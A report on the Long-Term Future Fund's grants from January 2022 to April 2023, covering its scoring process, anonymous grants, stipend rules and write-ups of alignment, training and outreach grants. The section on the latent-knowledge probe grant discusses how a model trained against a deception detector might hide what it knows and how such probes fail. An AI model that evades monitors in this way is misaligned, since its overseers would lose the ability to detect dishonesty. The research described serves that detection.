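# The Long-Term Future Fund's April 2023 grant report

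## The fund, how it decided, and what the report covers

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that made mostly small grants to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, above all from artificial intelligence. Donors left the choice of grants to a small group of fund managers. The fund belonged to EA Funds, a donation platform that the Centre for Effective Altruism built in early 2017. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement of people who try to work out how money and careers can do the most good. The LTFF opened in 2017 and closed in August 2026, and *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* gives its managers' reasons for closing it.

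The fund took its name from longtermism, the view that improving the prospects of future generations is among the most important things people can do now, since those generations may vastly outnumber everyone alive today. Its remit included pandemics and nuclear war, but most of its money went to AI safety, especially AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the aims people intend. The managers preferred individuals and new projects to established organisations. Someone who wanted six months' living costs to try alignment research had few other funders to apply to.

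Money for such work was plentiful for most of 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was financing a new grantmaker called the Future Fund, which aimed to give large sums quickly to the same causes. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, which ended the Future Fund. More people then applied to the LTFF, while the whole field had less money.

The LTFF's managers published their report on 2 August 2023. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the grants from 1 January 2022 to 30 April 2023. Funding was plentiful for the first ten months of that period and scarce for nearly six months after. The six authors are Asya Bergal (who chaired the fund), Linchuan (Linch) Zhang, Oliver Habryka, Caleb Parikh, Thomas Larsen and Matthew Graves.

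### From application to decision

Until 2021 the fund took applications in three fixed rounds a year. Bergal became chair that February and replaced the rounds with rolling applications, so that anyone could apply at any time. Zhang and Parikh described what happened next in August 2023, in the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*

The chair assigned each application to one fund manager, the "principal investigator", who assessed its drawbacks, cost and likely benefits and gave it a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score exceeded the funding bar, which the managers moved between 2.0 and 2.9 as the money available changed. With a bar of 2.5, for example, the fund would approve an application with scores of 4 and 2 but reject one with scores of 4 and 0. The chair and Parikh, who directed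 EA Funds, also reviewed the size of each grant.

Managers mostly used the scores to express how likely an application was to deserve funding, and they didn't choose the exact number carefully when a case was clearly above or below the bar. A score of 4 therefore doesn't mean a grant was twice as good as one with a 2, and the scores are a poor guide to which grants the managers thought best.

It is also unclear how much averaging went on. The answers in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2023) do not quite match. Habryka wrote that in the vast majority of cases one manager evaluated the grant and the chair then checked the result. Zhang wrote that there were usually two or three raters. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, added that more people scored an application when it was close to the bar or when a mistake would matter more. These answers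 are consistent if the chair counts as a rater. Even so, the "average" for a typical small grant was probably one person's judgement, checked by a second person.

The fund made little use of explicit calculation. One manager guessed that its evaluators did a back-of-the-envelope estimate for 5–20% of grants. Another described comparing proposals with a "breakeven" grant, one only just worth making. If a proposal cost three times as much as the breakeven grant, the manager asked whether three breakeven grants would do more good. This method accounts for cost without putting a number on the good a grant does, but it depends heavily on the manager's sense of what a breakeven grant looks like.

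Managers disagreed about some applications. Zhang listed proposals with both a large upside and a large downside, research that one manager found exciting and another thought useless, and applicants with strong references whose ideas nobody at the fund believed in. By 2023, though, managers had little time to argue about such cases.

### Sixteen months of grants

Bergal and colleagues report that the fund recommended $13.0 million and paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, a mean of about $37,200. The version of the report on the fund's own website carries a third total at its head, $12.6 million, without an explanation. (The same page has a "payout date" of 1 April 2023, which is neither the end of the period nor the day of publication.)

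The report also does not reconcile the first two totals, which differ by $0.84 million. It mentions two grants, worth $0.501 million, that the fund referred to other funders, and three approved grants, worth about $0.33 million, that the fund had not yet paid. Together these come to $0.83 million, which may explain the gap if the fund counted referred grants as recommended.

The fund accepted 50.0% of applications excluding desk rejections (refusals without a full evaluation), and 37.4% including them. These rates are higher than the other published numbers suggest. Applications averaged 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in the first part of 2023. At that pace, close to 1,200 applications arrived during the sixteen months, and 327 grants would be about 28% of them. The official rates presumably leave out withdrawn or pending applications, but the report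 does not define the rates.

The report did not include a breakdown by cause, and the fund did not have good figures when a reader asked for one. The grant table gives a rough picture. Most of its roughly 260 rows are for AI safety. These cover stipends for independent research, money to study machine learning, support for doctoral students, mentoring programmes, and a smaller set of projects on AI governance, meaning the policies and institutions that might control the technology. About 16 rows concern biosecurity. A handful deal with nuclear war, forecasting, or meetups and training for the rationality community, a group that tries to reason better and has close ties to effective altruism.

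The listed grants range from $745 to $401,537. More than half are below $25,000, and few are close to the mean of $37,200. About a tenth of them (around 26) are for $100,000 or more, and these total roughly $4.3 million, about two-fifths of the money in the table.

The report gives the managers' reasoning for only 15 grants. The fund had once published such write-ups regularly, but they took a lot of the managers' time, and EA Funds had moved to a public database that lists the grantee, the amount and a short summary of each project. The 2023 report partly returned to the older practice and also asked for donations.

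### A part-time fund under strain

Bergal announced in the report that she would step down as chair by the end of October 2023. In reflections published the same day, she focused on what had gone badly. In 2020, the fund made 34 grants from 211 applications. From March 2022 to March 2023, it made 263 from 878, so the share of applications it funded rose from 16% to 30%.

The staff had not grown to match. Most fund managers had other jobs and worked three to ten hours a week for the fund, and Parikh was the only full-time employee of EA Funds. Habryka estimated total staff time at around 1.5 full-time equivalents for about 250 grants a year. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy, which was the largest funder in this area and provided about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022.

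She thought the fund's setup was wrong for its workload. Nobody formally managed the fund managers, so nobody could count on them to work a set number of hours. Rolling applications, which she still thought had brought in better grants, replaced a few predictable busy periods with hundreds of separate deadlines. She had also become a bottleneck, because she assigned applications, tracked deadlines and reviewed every application that only one manager had read. The collapse of FTX then brought more applications and harder decisions, and left at least one manager overwhelmed with the aftermath. The table lists 19 grants decided in November 2022 and only three in December.

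Applicants noticed the delays. The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. Bergal gave a mean of 54 days, but it covers the fund's whole history and she called it very unstable, so comparing it with the median doesn't show how uneven the waits were in this period. She said that a small number of applicants had waited a very long time. In September 2023, Zhang estimated a median of about a month and a mean of about two months.

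In the session with Zhang and colleagues, a commenter, Ryan Carey, pointed out that the fund's website still promised an answer within eight weeks, and typically in four. He argued that a fund that could not keep to its own deadlines did not "have it together". Habryka thought this unfair after a fivefold rise in grant volume. Abraham Rowe, who had raised money for conventional nonprofits, guessed that a two-month response was faster than 80% of institutional funders. That comparison is reasonable for an organisation seeking its annual budget, but less helpful for a researcher whose stipend is about to run out, and many of the people the LTFF served were in that position. Nobody disputed Carey's narrower complaint that the fund should have told applicants how long they would really wait, and Bergal called the outdated promise "real bad".

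Bergal thought that service to applicants had suffered but saw no particular reason to think that the choice of grants had. This was her impression, and the fund had no systematic evaluation to support it. She also said the fund's culture had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine", which gives some reason to doubt her view of the grants, because managers who rarely discuss their grants with each other have fewer chances to catch mistakes.

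### Grants without a public report

Fifty-two of the 327 grantees asked not to be reported publicly, so the report gives only their number and their combined total, $1.41 million. They account for 16% of the grants and about 12% of the money, averaging about $27,000 each. They appear to be separate from the roughly 70 rows listed as "Anonymous" in the table, which show each grant's purpose, amount and month.

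The policy dates from November 2021, when *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (abergal and Jonas_, 2021) announced that an individual or a new organisation could decline a public report with almost no effect on the chance of funding. For an established organisation, declining might count slightly against the application.

Bergal argued that publicity kept good applicants away. Several people had told the fund that they were not applying because of it. Some worried about future employers, and someone seeking mental health support might not want the whole field to know. She hoped to make the LTFF the default source of money for individuals, and thought "the benefits to funding more people outweigh the costs to transparency". She still held that view in 2023. She cared more about the good a fund can do by making more good grants than the good it can do by informing public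 discussion of what is worth funding, though she allowed that others might not.

Devon Fritz, a commenter, objected that donors could no longer tell whether they agreed with the fund's priorities. For example, he doubted that paying for mental health support was a good way to improve the long-term future, but without reports he would never know the fund was doing it. He suggested publishing the type of grant and the total while withholding grantees' names. Bergal liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of being listed even in broad categories. The "Anonymous" rows in the 2023 report are close to what Fritz suggested.

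Other critics were harsher. Under the same EA Funds announcement, one commenter called the fund a "black box" and asked how donors could know that the money was not going to charities run by the managers' friends. Another said he did not demand that the managers publish their full reasoning, but he did expect them to account for money they held on trust. Zhang replied that people who did not trust the managers' judgement should probably give elsewhere. He added that a list of grantees could not rule out fraud, and that this was a job for auditors. He assumed that the parent charity had auditors but had not verified it.

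Zhang was largely right about fraud. But an auditor can confirm that a researcher received $30,000 without judging whether the researcher was a sensible choice or a friend of the evaluator, which was much of what the critics wanted to know. A former fund manager had a similar worry, writing in 2023 that she had decided not to return partly because she had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision.

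It is also unclear who paid for the private grants. In April 2022, Parikh had assured donors that EA Funds referred private grants to private funders, so that ordinary donations would not go to projects donors could not see. The 2023 report seems inconsistent with this, because it includes the 52 private grantees in the fund's own total and lists only two grants as referred to other funders for evaluation.

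One proposed remedy was to let donors earmark their money for public grants. The objection is that if 10% of spending is private, donors could earmark up to 90% of donations and the fund could still make the same grants, because the unrestricted money would cover the private ones. Zhang thought earmarking would have effects well before that point. If donors earmarked 80% of the money, the private grants would have to come out of the remaining 20%, and half of what the unrestricted donors gave would pay for grants they could not see. At the 12% private share in the report, it would be nearly three-fifths. Zhang expected few donors to find that attractive. He also suspected that the objectors cared less about where the marginal dollar went than about not feeling like suckers.

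The fund did not adopt earmarking during the period the report covers, but complete secrecy became less common afterwards. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues), which covers May 2023 to March 2024, counts 25 grantees who asked only for anonymity and still appear in the table. Their grants totaled $790,251. Another 13 grantees, whose grants totaled $529,819, asked not to be included in public reports at all.

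## Grants for alignment research and how stipends were set

Five of the 15 write-ups in Bergal and colleagues' report cover grants for technical alignment research, which total $732,480. The evaluators had to decide without knowing which line of research, if any, would make advanced AI safe. Habryka mostly dealt with this by judging the researcher. Larsen also judged the project, asking how likely the team was to succeed and whether success would help.

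### Backing people whose direction is in doubt

The largest of the five grants was $220,000 for Alexander Turner to spend a year studying shard theory and the inner workings of AI systems that learn from rewards. According to shard theory, which Turner helped formulate, learning from rewards gives an agent many separate motives, each active in certain situations, rather than one overall goal. The fund approved the grant in April 2023 and had not yet paid it when the report came out.

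The managers knew Turner well by then. Bergal and colleagues list a grant to him in every year from 2019, including $30,000 each in 2020 and 2021 and $31,500 in 2022. In March 2023 the fund awarded $115,411 to a team of five under Turner for work on "steering vectors", a way to change a language model's output by editing its internal state.

Habryka, who evaluated the $220,000 grant, disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction of most of Turner's research. Turner's earlier work on proving when AI systems will tend to seek power had not excited him, and neither did shard theory. He still thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years, because Turner did good work within the directions he chose and found more there than Habryka had expected. Habryka argued that work showing an evaluator to be partly wrong about a direction is more important to encourage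 than work whose effects the evaluator is already sure of.

A fund has good reason to support some research directions its evaluators doubt, because if it pays only for those they already believe in, it has little chance of finding out that they were wrong. But it is hard to say what would count against such a grant. Habryka wrote that he didn't have space to explain how Turner's research had changed his mind, so donors can't tell whether the work was surprisingly good or his expectations had been too low.

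Habryka relied much more on other people when he evaluated Vanessa Kosoy's grant. The fund gave her $100,000, half of her stipend for two years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, paid the other half. Kosoy's "learning-theoretic agenda" tries to build a mathematical theory of how agents learn and act, precise enough to prove things about whether an AI system is aligned. Habryka had engaged little with it and couldn't find anyone to explain it to him fairly simply. But he had good references for her, and her comments in online discussions suggested a deep understanding of the alignment problem. His best guess, which he did not particularly trust, was that the work would expose confusions in how people expect machine intelligence to behave, and so help researchers choose between approaches.

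A funder can learn from references like these that knowledgeable people respect the researcher, and perhaps that the mathematics is sound. They are much weaker evidence that the mathematics will matter for AI safety, because the referees have no successful alignment theories to compare it with. In a field this small, the referees may also share the researcher's assumptions. Habryka judged the quality of Turner's work himself and deferred to Turner only on what to work on. For Kosoy, he deferred on quality as well, pointing to her public blog posts as the output of the research without assessing them.

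### Steering vectors and Turner's later work

Turner's case is easier to check against results. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart et al., 2023) describes the method his team developed. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded a model's activations at one layer for the prompt "Love" (*h*₊) and for the prompt "Hate" (*h*₋), then subtracted the second from the first to get a steering vector. While the model processed a new prompt, they multiplied this vector by a chosen strength, *c*, and added it to the activations at the same layer, changing them from *h* to *h* + *c*(*h*₊ − *h*₋). GPT-2 normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added it produced a declaration of love.

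The method works without retraining the model and needs as few as two prompts. When a "weddings" vector was added at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's outputs were about weddings, compared with about 2% without it. The gains were smaller on a more useful task, reducing toxicity. Steering lowered the average toxicity score of Meta's open model OPT from 0.134 to 0.112, but made its text less fluent. It lowered the newer Llama 3's score from 0.114 to 0.108.

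Other researchers adopted the technique. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, by Rimsky, Gabrieli, Turner and colleagues, averages the difference over many pairs of examples instead of relying on one. SERI MATS, now called MATS, is a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. It lists steering vectors among the outputs of its mentoring, and its page *Alex Turner* calls them a "now-staple technique".

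Steering vectors are not dependable, however. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports tests with seven types of prompt, in which the vectors worked on average but their effect varied widely from one sample to the next and often went in the wrong direction. At Google DeepMind, Turner and others trained steering vectors for Gemini 1.5 models and at first raised scores on a truthfulness test by more than 10%. After an update to the models, the vectors no longer beat well-chosen prompts, and the team ended the project.

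How much credit the fund deserves is debatable. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that another group extracted steering vectors from language models in 2022, using a slower method, and that a third group independently developed something similar to their own. The field would probably have had the technique fairly soon without the fund's $115,411. The fund paid for an early, simple version and shares the credit for it with MATS.

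MATS's *Team Shard*, which describes the group Turner mentors, credits shard theory with helping to produce steering vectors. If that is right, Habryka, who had doubts about the theory, underrated it as a research direction. But this is the view of people who work on the theory, and the group that independently found a similar method did so by training classifiers on activations. Shard theory may have led Turner to the idea, but it doesn't seem to have been necessary.

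The $220,000 is harder to trace. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which has the same grantmaking team as the LTFF, wrote that Turner had already produced one paper from a grant with a stipend "on the higher side", probably meaning this grant. By November 2023 he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, so he may not have drawn the full year's money. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner (2026) explains that he left the company in June 2026 in protest at its contract with the Pentagon. He then became an independent alignment researcher.

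### A probe for what a model knows

Larsen's longest write-up covers a $167,480 grant to Kaarel Hänni, Kay Kozaronek, Walter Laurito and Georgios Kaklamanos, who wanted six more months to work on a hard problem they had encountered at SERI MATS. A language model can output something false even when its activations contain the right answer. The team hoped to detect this kind of dishonesty by extending a method from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022).

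The method looks for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to truth, without using labels for which statements are true. Burns and colleagues start with a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and give the model two texts, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No". They record the activations for each text and subtract the average for all texts with the same answer, which removes the difference due to the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. A small classifier, called a probe, then turns each set of activations into a probability that the text is true.

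A statement and its negation can't both be true, so the two probabilities should sum to 1. Burns and colleagues train the probe to minimise a penalty with two parts:

- consistency: [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]²
- confidence: [the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no)]²

Four possible outputs for the question about cats receive these penalties:

| *p*(yes) | *p*(no) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
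| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A probe that always outputs 0.5 and 0.5 has learned nothing, but it passes the consistency test because its probabilities sum to 1. The confidence term penalises this output. That term would not be enough alone, because a probe could satisfy it by labelling both statements false. Even with both terms, a probe that gets everything backwards has the same penalty as one that gets everything right, as the last row shows. Burns and colleagues scored the probe's answers both as given and reversed, and kept the better result.

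The probe was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own bias-corrected answers. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. A test more relevant to detecting dishonesty used prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. These prompts lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the probe's accuracy on that model.

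Larsen thought that uncovering a model's knowledge was an important part of alignment, but he expected this approach to give only "slightly better monitoring". His main worry was what would happen if a developer trained a model against the detector. If the probe flags a model as deceptive and the developer retrains it until the flags stop, the model may have become honest, or it may now represent the truth in a way that the probe misses. Larsen expected the detector to fail under this kind of training, so the developer could use it to notice deception but not to fix it. He still saw some value in that, since evidence of deception could help persuade people to stop building more capable systems in time.

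Larsen was also lukewarm about the plan. The application was not very specific, and the best ideas he found in the team's earlier writing didn't "seem amazing". One was to connect the probe to research on how networks compute their answers, and another was to check two statements together, which gives more constraints than a single statement and its negation. None of the four had an established research record, although they had published several papers. Strong references from Burns himself and from John Wentworth, a SERI MATS mentor, made Larsen much more enthusiastic. So this grant also depended on deference, but on the narrower question of whether the team could extend Burns's own method, which Burns was well placed to judge.

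In December 2023, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the method's penalty has no special connection with truth. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, there is a probe with zero penalty that gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Training might still avoid such probes, so the researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, also ran experiments. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of guessing, and many of the probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

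Two of the grantees worked on a repair. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, including Hänni, 2024) averages the activations of the "Yes" and "No" texts for each question. Averaging cancels what differs between the texts, including which is true, and keeps what they share, such as the word "Banana". The method then groups questions with similar averages and subtracts the mean within each group, which removes most of the distraction before the probe is trained. On Mistral-7B, a small open model, accuracy with the distracting words rose from 0.53 to 0.77. A probe trained on correct answers reached 0.94.

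This is a real improvement, but a problem for catching lies remains. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the repaired probe was right 76% of the time on a set of tricky factual claims, compared with 65% for a plain prompt. Laurito and colleagues conclude that their method can't separate what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would know. They didn't train a model against the probe, so they didn't test Larsen's main worry. His modest forecast looks about right. They thank the LTFF and Manifund, a funding platform, for supporting Hänni and Laurito during part of the work, so the fund can claim some credit.

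### Two smaller cases

Joseph Bloom received $50,000 for six months' work on decision transformers, which use the same architecture as language models but choose actions in a game or simulated world. Bloom wanted to find the circuits, or groups of connected components, that produce these choices. Larsen liked his first results in a simple environment and thought few people were studying such models. A reference placed Bloom among the top three participants in ARENA, a training course for alignment engineers.

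Larsen discussed what would happen without the grant in more detail than in most write-ups. Bloom would look for other funding and, if he found none, a job at an AI safety organisation. Larsen thought a job would usually be more productive than working alone and encouraged him to apply, but the posts were competitive and Bloom might well not get one. By August 2023 Bloom had received further funding, and Anthropic had mentioned his work in a research update. Laurito and colleagues also used TransformerLens, a software library for studying models' activations, which they credit to Neel Nanda and Bloom. They date the library to 2022, before the grant, so it is better evidence of Bloom's ability than of what the money achieved.

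Leap Laboratories, a new organisation led by Jessica Rumbelow, received $195,000 for a year to build interpretability tools that would work on any type of model. Such tools help people understand how AI systems reach their outputs. The evaluator justified the grant in two sentences, saying that trends in AI made such general methods necessary and that interpretability research is easy to verify and replicate. The write-up does not assess Rumbelow or her plan, which is surprising for a grant nearly four times the size of Bloom's. The report came out five months after the decision and gives no results.

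The latent-knowledge work suggests that the claim about verification is half right, because replicating a result is easier than verifying what it means. Other researchers could rerun the method and find its weakness within a year. But Farquhar and colleagues found high accuracy on ordinary prompts, as Burns and colleagues had, and still disputed what the probe was detecting.

### Seventy per cent of an industry salary

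Most of this money was for living expenses. In an appendix to the report, Parikh explained how the fund usually set stipends, especially for new and unproven grantees. The fund manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar industry work in the place where they planned to do the project, and compared the request with 70% of that figure. If the two were close, the fund paid what the applicant had asked for. Otherwise the manager considered changing the amount, but was more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one, so applicants who requested low stipends tended to receive them.

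Habryka described the 30% discount as a compromise, because very low pay would push talented people into industry, while high pay with little supervision would attract "grifters". He also thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more, because they pay for things an employer would often cover, such as health insurance and payroll taxes.

A hypothetical researcher who could earn $200,000 in industry would receive $140,000 under the 70% rule. If Habryka's addition applies to that figure, the stipend rises to between $168,000 and $196,000, the upper end of which is nearly the full industry salary. By the same arithmetic, Turner's $220,000 is consistent with an industry salary of about $224,000 to $314,000.

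Turner's rate was unusually high. If the other grants went entirely to stipends, Bloom's came to $100,000 a year and the Hänni team's to about $84,000 each. Kosoy's was also about $100,000 a year, including MIRI's half. In a separate discussion, a guest fund manager wrote that someone who could earn $300,000 would probably not get 70% of that, while someone who could earn $50,000 might get all of it or more. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund defended Turner's high stipend by citing his earning potential and the quality of his past research.

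A commenter on the report asked why the fund compared its grantees with industry, when most of them seemed to be doing academic work, and cited the University of California's pay scale. Someone replied that professors also get prestige, tenure and "the ability to tyrannize your grad students", while the LTFF can offer only money. Others questioned the pay scale, which covers ten campuses, many of them in cheaper places than Berkeley, and may leave out consulting income. One person found a Berkeley computer science professor paid over $300,000, and another found one paid $150,000.

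These replies deal with professors, but the fund said in a reply that most grantees were between graduate student and early professor in seniority. Graduate students and postdocs usually earn much less than 70% of an industry salary. The better comparison depends on what the person would otherwise do. Unless the applicant asks for less, the 70% rule treats a software engineer leaving a technology company the same as someone who would otherwise start a doctorate, though only the engineer gives up an industry salary.

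Another commenter, who worked for a health organisation in Uganda, struggled to reconcile spending $100,000 on one person's six months of AI safety work with the more than 50,000 patients his organisation could treat for the same money. He attributed this to a difference in priorities and welcomed the detailed write-ups. Parikh responded to concerns about grant size by saying that some grantees could earn over $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies, and that smaller grants would push some of them into private industry.

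After FTX collapsed, Habryka was no longer sure that the fund should pay this much. Many good projects could not keep paying at their old rates, and he thought it might be right to cut stipends substantially and lose some talented people, so that the field could survive the next shock. He was very uncertain, particularly about AI alignment. Growing public concern about AI might bring in more money, or it might bring in more researchers, whose competition for grants would lower their pay.

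## Grants for training, events, new organisations and outreach

The other ten write-ups in the 2023 report cover grants worth $878,754. Most of this money went towards getting more people to work on AI safety, or to hear about it, rather than towards research itself. A year's stipend pays for one year of research, while a programme that brings ten people into the field for a decade could lead to a hundred years of research. But the programme only adds those hundred years if the newcomers wouldn't have joined anyway and someone is willing to employ them afterwards.

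### SERI MATS and its alumni

The largest of the ten grants was $316,000 in June 2022 for the mentoring programme SERI MATS, which at the time lasted eight weeks and took place in a shared office in Berkeley. The programme had seven mentors, including John Wentworth, who later gave the Hänni team a reference. Asya Bergal originally evaluated the application, and Caleb Parikh wrote up the grant.

Parikh explained that junior researchers had very few ways to try alignment work when SERI MATS began. Many had to find a mentor by sending cold emails or meeting someone at a conference. He thought the programme had substantially increased the number of mentored places and was performing "a vital role in building the talent pipeline". By the time of the write-up, it had 15 mentors and far more qualified applicants than places.

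He was puzzled that AI safety organisations didn't run larger internships themselves. His best guess was that MATS looked after its participants better than an organisation running a small internship for the first time would. But an internship can lead directly to a job at the same organisation, while many MATS participants went on to LTFF grants for independent projects.

MATS has grown greatly, and by August 2026 it had supported more than 630 researchers, who had co-written over 215 papers. In autumn 2026, it reported that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni were working in AI alignment, transparency and security. Kidd, answering on behalf of MATS, put the figure at 80% for people who took part before 2025, and said that 10% of them had founded AI safety organisations or teams. MATS lists Apollo Research, Timaeus and Leap Labs among these. The LTFF also funded Leap Labs.

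A 2024 survey is more relevant to the 2022 grant, because it covers only the first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Richards reported that 78% of the 72 respondents were working on alignment, but only 46% of alumni responded. If none of the other alumni were working on alignment, the share would be about 36%. The true share is surely higher than that, but probably below 78%, because people who have left a field are less likely to answer questions about it.

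The 78% also includes 29% who were doing alignment research independently. Independent researchers need funding, and the LTFF provided it for many MATS alumni. Their presence in the field therefore partly reflects funders' willingness to keep supporting them.

The results of a four-month extension in 2024 were less encouraging. Participants generally needed money from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy to join. About five months after it ended, MATS heard from 18 of the 36 participants. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three were unemployed. Most participants had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of any of them succeeding. It attributed this partly to there being fewer safety jobs than people who wanted them.

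If jobs are the bottleneck, training more candidates may mostly change who gets hired. A 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni partly supports this. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Better skills help the field whoever gets the job. A stronger CV or a reference may only help one good candidate beat another, although it can also help employers choose better. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact because successful alumni are more likely to respond.

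Some alumni also end up making AI systems more capable, which is roughly the opposite of a safety fund's aim. In the 2024 survey, MATS found only three who described their work this way. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, and one of those two also worked on alignment.

MATS probably increased the number of capable people in AI safety, and the organisations its alumni founded created some of the jobs that were missing. It is harder to say how much of this was due to the LTFF, because money was plentiful in June 2022 and Parikh didn't discuss whether another funder would have funded MATS instead.

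### The workshop in Japan and counterfactual discounting

Parikh did consider this question for another grant. Conjecture, an AI safety company, received $72,827 to hold a two-day workshop in Japan with Araya, a Japanese AI company. Conjecture planned to invite about 40 people, half of them alignment researchers from the United States and Britain and the other half AI researchers. Parikh knew of very little AI safety outreach to strong academic communities in Asia and thought the basic case for the workshop was solid.

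Parikh's difficulty was that Conjecture had flexible money of its own. An organisation in this position has an incentive to ask a funder to support its most attractive project, even if it would have paid for that project itself. If the funder agrees, the grant's real effect is to pay for whatever the organisation does with the money it saved, which the funder might never have supported. Parikh also had concerns about Conjecture's leadership, and wasn't sure whether the workshop would give the company more influence in ways he would regret.

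The calculation can be written out. Let *V* be the value of the workshop, *p* the chance that Conjecture would have held it anyway, *W* the value of whatever it would do with the money it saved, and *H* the harm from any unwelcome influence. The grant is then worth:

(1 − *p*)*V* + *pW* − *H*

Suppose the workshop is worth 100 units, there is a 70% chance that it would have happened anyway, the alternative spending is worth 10 units, and the harm is 12. The grant is then worth 30 + 7 − 12 = 25 units, a quarter of the workshop's value. These inputs are invented, but Parikh also arrived at a quarter. He didn't publish a breakdown or claim that the discount was particularly reliable. At that discount, the fund was in effect paying about $291,000 for the workshop, and he still thought it worth funding.

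A fund that applies this reasoning consistently will favour individuals over organisations, because a researcher with no savings can't shift money in this way. The LTFF already preferred to fund individuals.

According to Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, the workshop drew 65 participants: 27 from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 online. In a survey afterwards, 91% of respondents said they would recommend it to a friend, and nearly all of those from Japan said they knew more about alignment than before. Araya hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full-time, and an online group for alignment in Japan grew to nearly 150 members.

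Participants who already knew the subject got much less out of it. Conjecture thought their research ideas had probably not advanced at all, and one Western participant said the event hadn't helped in any way. The organisers regretted not checking participants' ability before inviting them. They couldn't tell whether they had started a lasting conversation in Japan or brought together some bright people whose interest would fade.

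Conjecture's account also gives some evidence about *p*. The organisers sent the first invitations before they knew whether the fund would pay. The grant covered the event's costs and travel for some people who would not otherwise have come. So the workshop might well have gone ahead without the LTFF, but with fewer people, which fits a large discount better than a total one.

Other organisers held a technical AI safety conference in Tokyo in April 2024, with 105 people attending in person. AI Safety 東京's *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo* mentions the complaint that the 2023 workshop had offered little to experienced researchers, and the conference organisers deliberately offered them more. Interest in Japan clearly hadn't disappeared, but only 20% of the people who came were native Japanese speakers, so the conference is weak evidence that the 2023 workshop had reached the community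 Parikh had in mind.

### Contest winners, listeners and the public

Bergal evaluated a similar but simpler event. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a contest for ideas on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, which Burns and colleagues also worked on. The fund paid for a retreat where the winners could meet each other and professional researchers. Bergal thought the case was straightforward, because the contest had picked out people unusually likely to contribute and such retreats had a strong record of getting people more involved. The grant is listed as $54,543 in the write-up but $72,000 in the report's table, with no explanation for the difference.

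Bergal also recommended $23,544 for Daniel Filan to make 12 more episodes of AXRP, a podcast in which he interviews researchers about AI risk. That is a little under $2,000 an episode, including hosting, editing and transcripts. She thought that researchers talking informally would reveal why they were doing the work and how confident they were in it, which papers often leave out. Filan sent survey data on how listeners rated the podcast, but she didn't look at it closely because she already expected to approve the grant. Habryka, who used the podcast himself, had struggled to understand Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda and had heard that her AXRP interview was a better introduction than anything before it.

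Jeffrey Ladish asked for $98,000 to cover six months of living and operating costs for Palisade Research, a new organisation that would assess the risks of AI and communicate them to the public and governments, with a focus on cybersecurity. Parikh was particularly excited about demonstrations of what AI systems could do in a cyberattack, which might increase support for slowing AI development. He was generally sceptical of people who go into policy without trying something lower-stakes first, because a clumsy attempt can do harm. Ladish reassured him by developing his plans with more experienced policy professionals. The fund had approved the grant but not yet paid it when the report came out.

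Habryka had a different worry about outreach when he evaluated a $22,000 grant for Skyler Crossman to support meetups for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. Most people come to these meetups to learn interesting things and make friends. If a funder pays the organiser to turn them into AI safety researchers, the organiser has a reason to mislead them, and the group may suffer. Habryka didn't resolve this worry, and went ahead mainly because the grant was small. The table also lists a $130,000 grant to Crossman, awarded four months earlier, to develop rationality groups worldwide. That grant was large enough to justify settling the question, but the report contains no write-up of it.

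### Consciousness and prediction markets

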